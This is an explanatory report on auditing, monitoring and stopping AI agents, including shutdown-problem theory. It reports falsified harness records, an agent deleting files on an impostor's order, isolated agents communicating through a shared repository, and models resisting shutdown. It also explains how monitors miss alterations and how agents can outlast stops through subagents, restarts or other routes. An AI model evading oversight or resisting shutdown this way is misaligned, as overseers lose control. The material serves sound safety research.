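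In another test, the harness reported failed software tests as passed to both the model and the record, so the stored model traffic contained the same false result. The operating-system log still showed that the test process had failed, which exposed all 11 runs with false reports and raised no false alarms in 14 control runs. Without that log, the second writer would have missed all 11.

The outside record needs only about 1.08 times as much storage as the harness's record, but the prototype used 2.78 times as much because it stored repeated copies. Passing the model traffic through the outside recorder added a median delay of about 1.2 milliseconds.

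The study covers short coding tasks of at most seven minutes, five harnesses and one operator. The same team designed the alterations and the rules for catching them. The 84 clean records are too few to exclude a false-alarm rate of around 3%. The second writer cannot see a run's last tool result if the harness never sends it to the model, and one of the two missed alterations was of this kind. The method also assumes that the operator is honest, because an operator could rewrite the outside record. To check that record, the researchers compared it with the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and the two matched exactly.

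For the document agent, the mail gateway is already a second writer for email, and the authorization server is one for grants. The firm has no second writer for the agent's other actions. Zhao and colleagues suggest naming a second writer for each class of consequential action in every deployment and routinely comparing its record with the agent's. The gateway's record of four deliveries is of little use unless someone compares it with the agent's log, which has only three entries.

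### Log volume, alerts and delay

A log prevents harm only if a person or program reads it, recognises a problem and acts before the next harmful action. An agent that carries out 1,000 tasks a day, with 20 calls each, produces 20,000 entries. At five seconds per entry, reading them all would take almost 28 hours. A person can read a sample or look up one run after a complaint, but routinely reviewing every entry requires software.

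The largest published example is OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI says the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of complete agent runs) in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many from staff deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, which a small team can investigate. If the total was 20 million trajectories, about one in 20,000 triggered an alert.

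OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, and found further incidents. This is encouraging, but it is a developer's claim about its own system. The comparison also can't establish the monitor's miss rate, because it leaves out any subtle incident that neither the employees nor the monitor recognised.

The same error rate creates more work for reviewers as an agent makes more calls. Yuan and colleagues' tool Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless calls in their small test. At that rate, an agent making 20,000 harmless calls a day would cause about 240 false alarms, and reviewing them at two minutes each would take one person eight hours.

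False alarms are a bigger problem when alterations are rare. Suppose one record in a thousand has been altered, and Claude Sonnet 5 reads them all with the error rates from the Hearsay study. Per thousand records, it would raise about 52 false alarms and have roughly an even chance of catching the altered one. Only about one alert in a hundred would be correct, so staff may stop investigating alerts carefully.

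Even a correct alert may come too late. In the constructed records for Alvarez's email, the gateway delivers the message one second after the time in the agent's log entry, too soon for any reviewer to stop it. An alert could still limit a longer run. If an agent sends 200 wrong emails at ten-second intervals, someone who stops it after five minutes prevents about 170 of them, while someone who reads the log at the end of the week prevents none. In some incidents in 2026, the delay lasted months.

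OpenAI's monitor also checks actions only after the agent has taken them. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that lower latency could eventually allow it to check them beforehand. The monitor would then act as a confirmation step, and each false alarm would delay legitimate work.

### How much an imperfect log can reconstruct

A defender of ordinary logs could reply that investigators work out what happened even though they rarely have perfect evidence. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, makes a version of this argument, appealing to Saltzer and Schroeder's computer security principle that a system which cannot prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably. Tallam also argues that partial evidence can narrow down what an agent could have done, even if it does not establish exactly what the agent did.

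Zhao and colleagues' own analysis supports part of this reply. An incomplete log can prove that an agent broke a rule, but not that it always followed the rule. For example, the email `tx-23` had no grant, which is enough to refute a claim that every email in March complied.

The Hearsay results seem to support it too. Given the harness's record, the test output from before the run and the final code changes, the three models named the fault in 91%, 81% and 74% of the runs with Claude Sonnet 5. Given only the final code, none named it in more than 17%. In a smaller test, a majority of a five-person panel named the fault in 11 of 14 runs. These records therefore contain a lot of useful information, even though nobody outside the harness vouches for them.

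But "the fault" in this study is the software bug that the agent was asked to fix. A reader could name it correctly without knowing whether the agent had exceeded its authority or concealed something. Without the harness's record, and given only the earlier test output and the final code changes, Claude Sonnet 5 still named the bug in 64% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 39%. The scores also depend on the grader. The strictest of the three grading models accepted only 72%, 59% and 49% of the answers.

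The models acting as readers did much worse at reconstructing the run itself. Dai and colleagues compared the steps each model listed with the actions on the task's files that the outside software had recorded. The models typically recovered only 33% to 40% of these recorded actions, though they rarely invented steps.

The deliberately falsified aider records are the hardest evidence for the defender to explain. When the records contained an invented statement about the tests, Claude Sonnet 5 still named the fault in 86% of the runs. But when the researchers asked only what had happened, it quoted that statement as the agent's own report in all 14 runs. A reader can diagnose the fault correctly and still repeat a false account of what the agent did.

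An ordinary log is probably good enough for a developer who wants to fix an agent and has no reason to doubt the harness. It is much weaker evidence in a dispute over whether the agent or its operator left something out. Tallam's limits on what an agent could have done also depend on every action passing through a point that records it. The mail gateway's records can put an upper limit on how many emails the agent sent, but not on how many documents it uploaded through a website.

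## What happens when a person stops a running agent?

Spotting a problem in the log helps only if somebody can stop the agent. A running agent depends on its harness, its model, the systems its tools can reach and the computers it runs on. These often belong to different organisations, so a person can stop one part and leave another running.

### Where a stop can act

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the harness, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. Perez, a law professor, is mainly concerned with who has the authority to order a stop, but the list is just as useful to a firm deciding where to put its stop button. The table below adapts the list to the document agent, merging some of the places and adding a message typed into the chat,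 which is probably what most users would try first.

| Where the stop acts | What halts | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chat message | The agent's plan, if the model complies | The current call, and the whole run if the model does not comply | The user |
| The harness or its server | The loop, so the agent makes no new calls | Separate programs the agent has started, or a second copy of the harness | The user, the deployer or a cloud operator |
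| Credentials and network access | Calls to the systems that someone has cut off | Work through any other route | The deployer and the owners of those systems |
| The model provider's servers | New output from the model | The harness, with calls it has already received | The model provider |
| Processors or power | Everything on that equipment | Everything on other equipment | A data centre or utility; for processors, a chip maker or regulator |

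A chat message is the weakest of these ways to stop an agent. The model reads it only on the next pass of the loop, so it doesn't stop a command that is already running. Even then, the message works only if the model complies, and in experiments some models have carried on with their task.

A person can stop the harness whatever the model does because, as Perez points out, the harness is conventional software that conventional measures can stop. The usual difficulty is that the harness may have started other programs. If the document agent has launched a script that converts 300 files, the script may keep running after the harness stops. Many cloud services also restart a program that exits unexpectedly, so the harness could be running again within seconds.

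Revoking an agent's credentials still works if somebody restarts the harness. Alvarez's firm could set its authorization server to stop issuing grants and its mail gateway to reject the agent's account. But an agent that loses one tool may retry or switch to another tool or route. For example, a block at the mail gateway would not stop it from uploading a document through a web form. Revocation can also take time, because some services accept an access token until it expires without checking whether it has been revoked.

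A model provider can stop answering the harness's requests, but the harness may still execute any calls in the model's last reply. Some harnesses also switch to another company's model when the first stops responding. Cutting the power may damage the log that investigators will need, and a firm that rents its servers cannot cut their power itself. Governments have little direct control over hardware in use, since export controls on chips restrict who can acquire them, not what the owner runs on them.

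Perez describes the six sites as schematic, and another has already appeared in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test communicated through a shared repository of software components. Closing that repository would have separated the agents without stopping any of them. A firm that runs several agents should therefore know which files, message boards and databases they share.

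For the document agent, it makes sense to stop the harness and withdraw the agent's credentials together, since the firm controls both. Stopping the harness keeps the agent from looking for another route when its credentials stop working, and withdrawing the credentials limits what a restarted copy could do.

### Why the email stays sent

None of these stops would recall the email Alvarez approved. Suppose a second after the gateway delivers it, Alvarez notices that the summary names the wrong client and presses stop. The harness exits, the authorization server revokes the grant, and the model receives no more requests. But the email is already on the outside lawyer's mail server, which has no connection to any of these systems.

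Actions that the agent has handed to another system but that have not yet taken effect can also continue after the agent is stopped. If it gave the gateway three emails and the gateway has sent only one, the other two will go out unless a mail administrator deletes them from the queue. If it scheduled a reminder to the lawyer for Friday, the calendar system will send it whether or not the agent still exists. Perez gives the general rule that pending actions continue and completed changes remain in place.

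Perez therefore proposes limiting what an agent can make irreversible before a stop takes effect. For certain actions, the law could require a delay between the instruction and its final effect. A bank would hold a transfer before settling it, a storage system would keep deleted files recoverable, and a mail system would hold a message before sending it.

A firm can do this without waiting for a law. If the gateway had held every external email from the agent for two minutes, Alvarez could have stopped this one by deleting it from the queue. But every email would then go out two minutes late, and some actions cannot wait even that long. Perez would delay only actions whose potential harm justifies it, with exceptions where the delay is itself dangerous. A delay also helps only if someone checks the queue before it ends.

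### Pausing, redirecting, slowing and ending a run

A person who is worried about an agent can sometimes pause or redirect it instead of ending its run. A *pause* makes the harness wait before the next call, so Alvarez can check something and then let the agent continue. *Redirecting* gives the agent a new instruction mid-run. If the agent has begun to summarise the wrong letter, Alvarez can point it to the right one and keep the work it has already done. *Termination* ends the run permanently.

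*Throttling* limits how fast the agent can act and is particularly useful when nobody is watching. The firm's approval rule covers only emails with attachments, so a faulty agent could send other emails freely. At one every ten seconds, it would send 2,880 during an eight-hour night. A limit of 20 an hour, enforced at the gateway, would reduce that to 160, which would still be a serious problem but would leave the firm with far fewer emails to apologise for.

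AGENTSAFE, a 2025 framework from IBM, orders measures like these by severity. An operator first slows the agent's tool calls, then isolates sensitive resources, and in critical cases activates a kill switch that permanently ends the run. People may act sooner if they have a mild option. Someone who is only 30% sure something is wrong may hesitate to destroy three hours of work, but would lose little by pausing the run for a minute.

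Industrial engineers have long separated abrupt stops from controlled ones. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories:

- *Category 0* removes power immediately.
- *Category 1* brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power.
- *Category 2* brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

The distinction exists because an abrupt stop can itself cause harm. Perez explains that the running process in a chemical plant may be what controls heat and pressure, so operators have to shut it down in a set order. On its escalators, Washington's transit authority used a gentle stop for ordinary halts, which slows the steps over as much as 60 inches, and an immediate stop for emergencies.

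Killing an agent's harness resembles a category 0 stop. Letting the harness finish the current call, record the result and exit resembles category 1, and pausing it resembles category 2. If the document agent is moving 400 files to a new folder, a controlled stop is better because an abrupt one could leave a file half copied. If the agent is sending confidential files to a stranger, an abrupt stop is better because finishing the current call would disclose another file. The person stopping the agent needs both options and should be able to tell them apart at a glance.

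### What a safe state requires

A halted agent is in a *safe state* only if it causes no further harm, including through half-finished work. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk AI systems in a safe state, but according to Perez it doesn't define the term or specify how to reach such a state.

Perez recounts a railway disaster that shows how a stopped system can remain dangerous. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed, and the air pressure slowly leaked away. Shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed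 in the centre of the town and killed 47 people. Shutting down the locomotive was a reasonable response to the fire, but it also disabled the air brakes that were helping to hold the train.

An agent can have similar dependencies. Suppose the document agent gives an outside reviewer access to a folder and plans to remove that access an hour later. If Alvarez stops the agent before then, the reviewer keeps access until somebody notices.

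An orderly stop for this agent could take the following steps:

1. The harness refuses new calls from the model. It lets the current call finish or fail, and records the result.
2. The harness passes the stop to every subagent and background program it has started, and waits for each to confirm that it has ended.
3. The harness lists everything it has left in other systems, such as queued emails, scheduled jobs and temporary permissions. A person, or a separate program with its own access, cancels whatever should not remain.
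4. The harness saves a *checkpoint*, a record of how far the task had got.
5. The authorization server revokes the agent's grants, and the gateway blocks its account.
6. Somebody compares the agent's log with the gateway's for the minutes around the stop.

The order matters because if the firm revokes all access first, the harness may be unable to list its own scheduled jobs or close the folder. In an emergency the firm may still prefer to revoke access at once and have a person do the rest by hand. That person needs a list of what the agent had started, and the list has to be stored outside the agent before anything goes wrong.

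A person who stops an agent can easily overlook its subagents. If the document agent has handed the summaries to five subagents, each with its own copy of the credentials, stopping the parent may leave all five running with no parent to receive their results. Giving every subagent credentials that expire when the parent's do would block most of their outside actions even if the stop message never reached them.

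An agent that resumes from a checkpoint may repeat an action it took just before it was stopped. Suppose somebody kills the harness after the gateway has accepted an email but before the harness has stored the result. The checkpoint doesn't show that the email went out, so the resumed agent may send it again. To prevent this, the harness can look up the email's correlation identifier at the gateway before it retries. The same check could keep the firm from paying an invoice twice.

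Undoing what the agent did before the stop takes further work. Google Cloud has called for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that somebody can reverse them together. This suits file moves and database changes, where the system can store the earlier version. A sent email has no earlier version to restore, so the closest thing to undoing it is a second email asking the recipient to delete the first.

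The firm also has to decide who may restart the agent and after what checks, because an agent restarted with the same prompt, model and permissions may well repeat whatever made somebody stop it. Perez compares this with the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, which American regulators allowed to fly again only after each aircraft had received a specified set of corrections.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

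To find out how often people manage to stop a harmful system, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms and near misses. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. Perez settled the models' disagreements with rules registered before the full resolution began. By then, both models had finished classifying, and disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents had been reviewed. Excluding 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

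In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, the stop came mostly from institutions, such as regulators, courts and companies that withdrew a product. Only 32 stops came from a technical cutoff that acted inside the system in real time.

The 80% figure is not a failure rate for stop buttons. Perez did not count withdrawals made after the harm was complete as stops. When a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall in 2016, the mall withdrew its robots within days, but the incident still counts as "no stop". A database of harms will also miss most cases where somebody stopped a system before there was any harm to report. Most of the incidents involve problems such as false or abusive content and biased classification, where it is often unclear what pressing stop would mean.

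Only 120 of the 1,213 incidents involved what Perez calls agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. The category includes self-driving cars and patrol robots as well as software agents. Agentic systems were stopped in 32% of their incidents, compared with 18% for non-agentic tools.

Perez concludes that agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity for a stop, whereas for AI systems in general, the legal authority to stop them was usually missing. The conclusion rests on 35 agentic incidents in which a stop was possible in principle but absent. The technical capacity was missing in 30 of them, of which fifteen involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. A car that fails to recognise a lorry in time has a very different problem from an agent with too many permissions, so these cases are weak evidence about tools like the document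 agent.

The 35 cases also leave out more than half of the agentic incidents that nobody stopped. Of the 120 agentic incidents, 38 were stopped and 82 were not. A stop was absent in 35 of those 82. In the other 47, by Perez's coding, a stop was available but nobody used it. On these numbers, unused stops (47) were a more common problem for agentic systems than missing technology (30).

That comparison is shaky too. The two models agreed in only 60% of all incidents on whether a stop was feasible, and many of their disagreements were about whether a stop was available but unused or didn't exist. Where no other rule settled the matter, Perez counted the stop as available, which inflates the 47. The labels for how autonomous a system was were among the least reliable in the study, and the breakdown by autonomy was not one of the registered hypotheses. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult incidents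 on which the models had agreed, five needed correcting. The study gives firm reason to worry both about building a stop and about getting someone to press it, but it cannot show which is the bigger problem for software agents.

### How often users interrupt, and how much time they have

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and with Anthropic's public programming interface. New Claude Code users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work between receiving an instruction from the user and handing back control. Experienced users also let the agent act without asking more often, in more than 40% of sessions for users with around 750 sessions behind them, compared with about 20% for new users.

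One explanation is that experienced users have changed how they supervise. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and so has little need to interrupt, but one who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. The Decoder is more sceptical, emphasising that experienced users grant much more freedom without intervening much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points, while the share of sessions without manual approval rose by at least twenty.

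The figures do not show whether experienced users supervise well. Experienced users probably set harder tasks, and people who found the agent frustrating may have given up long before their 750th session. A user may interrupt because they caught a dangerous command or merely because they wanted a different variable name. The figures also come from a developer reporting on its own product. Programmers often sit in front of that product while using it, so the figures are weak evidence about an agent that runs overnight.

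In the same study, the median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute can miss all of it. The longest turns are getting longer, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. A 45-minute turn leaves plenty of time to interrupt, but few people will watch a screen for that long.

Early warnings can help, though perhaps not enough for a person acting alone. Perez cites *SafetyDrift* (2026), in which Dhodapkar and Pishori report a monitor that detected 94.7% of violations by agents gradually straying from their task, with an average of 3.7 steps of warning. If each step takes five seconds, a person has less than 20 seconds to see the alert, understand it and find the button. They would need to be watching the run already to have a chance of stopping it in time.

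For unattended agents, it is better if the alert pauses the run automatically and then calls a person to decide whether it should continue. The person no longer has to respond quickly. But each false alarm holds up the agent until somebody responds, which at night may not be until morning, so the firm would want to reserve automatic pauses for actions it could not easily repair the next day.

### What stopping costs

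The most obvious problem is lost work. If an agent is two hours into a task and has saved no checkpoint, terminating it wastes those two hours, and a user who knows this may wait too long to stop it. Half-finished changes can also be worse than either the old state or the new one. If the agent has updated 6,000 of 10,000 customer addresses in a database, the database will produce confusing errors until somebody works out which addresses were updated.

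A stop can also affect more people than intended. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, the company could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Because the stop was applied at the provider's servers, it also affected any business whose agents ran on those models. Anthropic restored access in stages and redeployed Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

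The same thing can happen inside a firm. If ten agents share one email account, blocking the account because of one of them stops the other nine. Giving each agent its own credentials therefore makes it easier to stop one agent, as well as to log what each one does. If an agent has taken over an essential service, the firm also needs another way to provide it. Perez argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to maintain a minimum level of service during an AI-related interruption, enough to triage patients or authorise payments.

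False stops are another drawback, and they increase with the number of people who can press a stop button. Greater Anglia, an English train operator, recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. An office is unlikely to have many pranksters, but an attacker could gain a lot by stopping a firm's agents at a chosen moment.

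An agent that obeys anyone who tells it to stop can also do damage. Perez describes a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira and colleagues, in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. On his instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to him. A stop command should therefore come through a channel that verifies who sent it, and should do nothing except stop the agent. With that restriction, a firm can let many employees pause an agent, because the worst an impostor can do is cause a delay. The firm can reserve deletion, transfers of access and restarts for a few people.

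### Getting people to use the stop

People may not use a stop button even when one is available. In February 2026, an escalator at Davis station near Boston caught Steven McCluskey's clothing, which tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that surveillance video showed riders passing for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone used the stop within about two minutes. Two accidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference, but people plausibly press a button sooner if they have been told they may.

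Aviation offers a less encouraging comparison. Airline rules require pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project, which Perez cites, found that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable approaches. Pilots are highly trained and have the means and authority to abandon a landing, so training and a clear rule are evidently not enough. The industry has responded with automated warnings that are hard to ignore.

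Regular stop drills would still be worthwhile for agents, because they test the equipment as well as the people. The firm in the example could give the document agent a folder of dummy files and a set of test addresses, let it run, and then, without warning, ask an employee who did not build it to stop it. Someone would time how long the employee took to find the control and how long the agent kept acting after that. They would then check the gateway, the authorization server and the job scheduler for any activity after the stop.

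A drill like this could reveal a harness that restarts itself, a subagent with its own credentials, or a stop button that only the absent administrator can see. It takes perhaps an hour. The firm should repeat it whenever it changes the harness or gives the agent a new tool, since either change can give the agent a way to act that the old stop does not cover. If the agent runs outside office hours, the firm should hold some drills then too.

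## Can an agent be built so that it accepts being stopped?

A stop command typed into the chat works only if the model complies, and an agent with broad enough access could also interfere with other ways of stopping it. Researchers have therefore studied whether developers can build an agent that has no reason to resist being stopped.

### Why an agent might avoid a stop

An agent can have a reason to avoid being stopped even without a survival instinct. Suppose the document agent's only goal is to file 400 documents, and someone wants to stop it after 250. If the stop succeeds, 150 documents go unfiled, so an agent that picks the plan with the best expected result will favour one in which it keeps running. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning applies to many other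 goals, because most goals are easier for an agent to achieve while it is running.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an agent can have several goals, one of which may be to respect what people want. Staying on would help with the filing but conflict with the request to stop, and this argument doesn't show which goal the agent would follow. Thorstad is mainly concerned with whether AI threatens human survival, but the point also holds for an office agent. Whether it resists being stopped depends on its goals and how it was trained to respond to a stop, and a designer can try to change both.

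### How interruptions can teach the wrong lesson

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong consider a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. It gets 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside, which matters more to its owner. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. The average reward for carrying boxes falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, which nobody intended. A robot that could disable its own stop button might learn to do so for the same reason.

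One solution starts by treating an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's actions rather than an event in its surroundings. When a person presses a stop button, the robot follows a substitute policy, such as standing still. Whether it then learns to avoid interruptions depends on how its learning rule handles the forced action.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning rules. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move the estimate part of the way towards a target. In the targets below, *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the next situation, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

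```
Q-learning:  r + γ · (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)
Sarsa:       r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action actually taken next
```

A small example from the paper shows the difference. In situation 1, the agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves it there, or an action that gives a reward of 1 and moves it to situation 2. There it can get another reward of 1, unless a person interrupts and forces it to take an action with a reward of 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5 and no interruptions, always choosing the actions with a reward of 1 gives a total value of 2, compared with 1.8 for always choosing the safe action.

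Suppose the agent has learned the correct values for a world without interruptions. In situation 2, the good action is worth 2 and the forced action is worth 1 (0 now plus half of 2 later). The agent chooses the better job and arrives in situation 2.

- Q-learning's target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 whether or not anybody interrupts, because the rule uses the best available action.
- Sarsa's target is also 2 if nobody interrupts. If somebody does, it is only 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, because the rule uses the forced action.

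If people interrupt half the time, Sarsa's target for the better job averages 1.75. The safe job's target is 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so Sarsa starts to rate the safe job higher only because it keeps the agent away from where people interrupt. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change fixes this. When a person interrupts, the modified rule uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

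The proofs require the agent to keep exploring, so the system must randomly ignore some button presses. This would be worrying in an emergency stop, although the share of ignored presses can shrink towards zero over time. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, so an agent may still have some bias early in its training.

Q-learning also loses its protection if the interruption is part of the agent's surroundings. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments, includes a tile that has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place and a button that disables the tile. An agent that maximises its reward will press the button. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly from the rewards it receives, are not safely interruptible without modification, according to the same paper. Developers commonly train language models with relatives of these methods,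 so the Q-learning result doesn't carry over to the document agent.

The document agent's model also usually learns nothing during a run, so if Alvarez stops it on Tuesday, that won't change how it responds to Alvarez on Wednesday. The problem the warehouse robot had with rain could return if the developer later trained a new model on records of interrupted runs and scored them all as failures.

Even a safely interruptible agent may prepare badly for a stop, because it learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. It would have no reason to save its progress before a nightly shutdown at 2 a.m. Orseau and Armstrong recognise this and say scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

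### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent with an incentive to accept oversight. The agent is a robot that tries to do what is good for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

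Suppose a robot assigns a 0.9 probability to an action being worth +10 to a person and a 0.1 probability to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the robot waits for a person who always decides correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. The robot therefore does better by leaving the off switch enabled, because it can learn from the person's decision whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the person is perfectly rational, and is strictly better when the robot also assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

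Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 9(1 − *e*) − 2*e* = 9 − 11*e*. If *e* exceeds 2/11, or about 0.18, the robot does better by acting without permission.

Most of that loss comes from the person wrongly refusing good actions. In this example, if they approve every good action but miss some of the bad ones, waiting is never worth less than 7, even if they approve everything. The robot then has no reason to avoid oversight, though the oversight may be useless. If they catch every bad action but wrongly refuse more than 22% of the good ones, the robot does better by bypassing them.

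Real reviewers can make both kinds of mistake. Dai and colleagues' human panel missed 63% of altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of genuine ones. At those error rates, waiting would be worth 8.1 − 1.26 = 6.84, slightly less than acting. Spotting an altered record is a different task from approving an email, so this shows only that the threshold is not unrealistically low.

The paper itself uses a more forgiving model of human error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. Applied to the same example, this model keeps waiting worthwhile until the person refuses about 21% of the good actions, at which point they approve only about 6% of the bad ones. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

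Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the person's permission depends on the action's value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is the best choice when Δ is positive. More uncertainty about the action's value therefore favours waiting if the person's decisions reflect what is good for them. The more strongly the robot's initial estimate favours or opposes the action, the more it loses when the person overrules it by mistake.

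This makes overconfidence dangerous. If the robot in the example puts the chance of harm at 1% when it is actually 10%, it will bypass anyone whose error rate exceeds about 2%. Two later papers on versions of the game, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), also find that when people make mistakes, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Making the robot as uncertain as possible would reduce the useful work it does, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

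The result depends on several assumptions:

- The robot's only aim is the person's good.
- There is one decision, and waiting costs nothing. If the delay cost 1 in the example, the robot would tolerate an error rate of only about 9%.
- The person's decision is the robot's only source of new information. Otherwise, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

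The first assumption is the hardest to meet in practice. Nobody knows how to check that a language model's only aim is the user's good, or that its uncertainty about what the user wants is accurate. The game shows why deferring could be sensible for an agent, but it doesn't provide a way to train one that defers.

### Thornley's theorems

The *shutdown problem* is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The philosopher Thornley proves three theorems that suggest these requirements are hard to meet together. The theorems are about the agent's preferences, which here means patterns in what it chooses and needn't imply any feelings.

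The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone or make someone more or less likely to press it. If six conditions hold, the agent will try to prevent the press when it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and try to cause the press when it prefers the other outcome. One condition is that the agent has no preference, for its own sake, about whether it has tampered with the button. Most of the others are ordinary requirements of consistent choice.

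This result would not apply to an agent with no preference either way, but the Second Theorem shows that such cases are rare. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it prefers more facts to fewer in both short and long runs. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four facts to the short run with three, because it prefers four facts to three in long runs. With zero to five facts possible in each run, there are 36 pairs of one short and one long run. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of them, and in each of the other 30 it has some reason to influence the button.

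The Third Theorem concerns patience, the willingness to accept a loss now for a larger gain later. A research agent needs some patience to be useful. For example, it should be willing to forgo discovering 50 facts today if that lets it discover 101 tomorrow. Under the theorem's conditions, such an agent would also forgo today's 50 facts to prevent somebody from shutting it down tomorrow. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice to control whether the shutdown button is pressed.

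To be sure an agent will not tamper with its stop button, a designer has to ensure that at least one of the conditions for tampering does not hold. The designer could train the agent to dislike tampering, but training can only punish the methods that somebody thought to include, so the agent may learn to avoid only those methods. Its dislike may also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity. The designer could also make the agent impatient, but that would reduce its usefulness.

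Thornley has since pursued a third approach, which drops the requirement that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Such an agent might have no preference between a short run with three facts and a long run with three, and still have none if the long run offered five. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer whichever run offered an extra fact. The agent would still prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, so it could do its job without favouring longer runs.

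Thorstad describes a 2026 experiment in which Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds. The agents collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. They learned to choose almost evenly between short and long games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. The training removed their preference for longer games, but they still prolonged the game about half the time.

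Thorstad objects that an agent that chooses evenly between short and long games collects less. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100, this agent averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. The loss can grow without limit as the long game offers more. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one because it compares the agent only with the best result for a game of the same length.

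Thorstad also questions how far the First Theorem applies to an agent that somebody has asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would do harm, as in the off-switch game, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply.

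For this reason, the theorems are more useful for showing what a guarantee would require than for predicting that the document agent will resist Alvarez. Thorstad's reply depends on the agent caring enough about the request, and Thornley points out that nobody can currently verify that a trained model will care enough in every situation it meets.

### What developers train for, and what tests show

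In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to undermine people's ability to correct or shut them down, though they may object openly. OpenAI's published rules prohibit its models from pursuing self-preservation or the avoidance of shutdown as goals. These documents describe what the companies aim for in training but don't show how reliably they achieve it. Anthropic's 2025 safety report for Claude 4 includes a test of how a model responds to a planned shutdown.

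In tests, some models have acted to avoid shutdown. Researchers disagree about whether this reflects anything like self-preservation or just unclear instructions.

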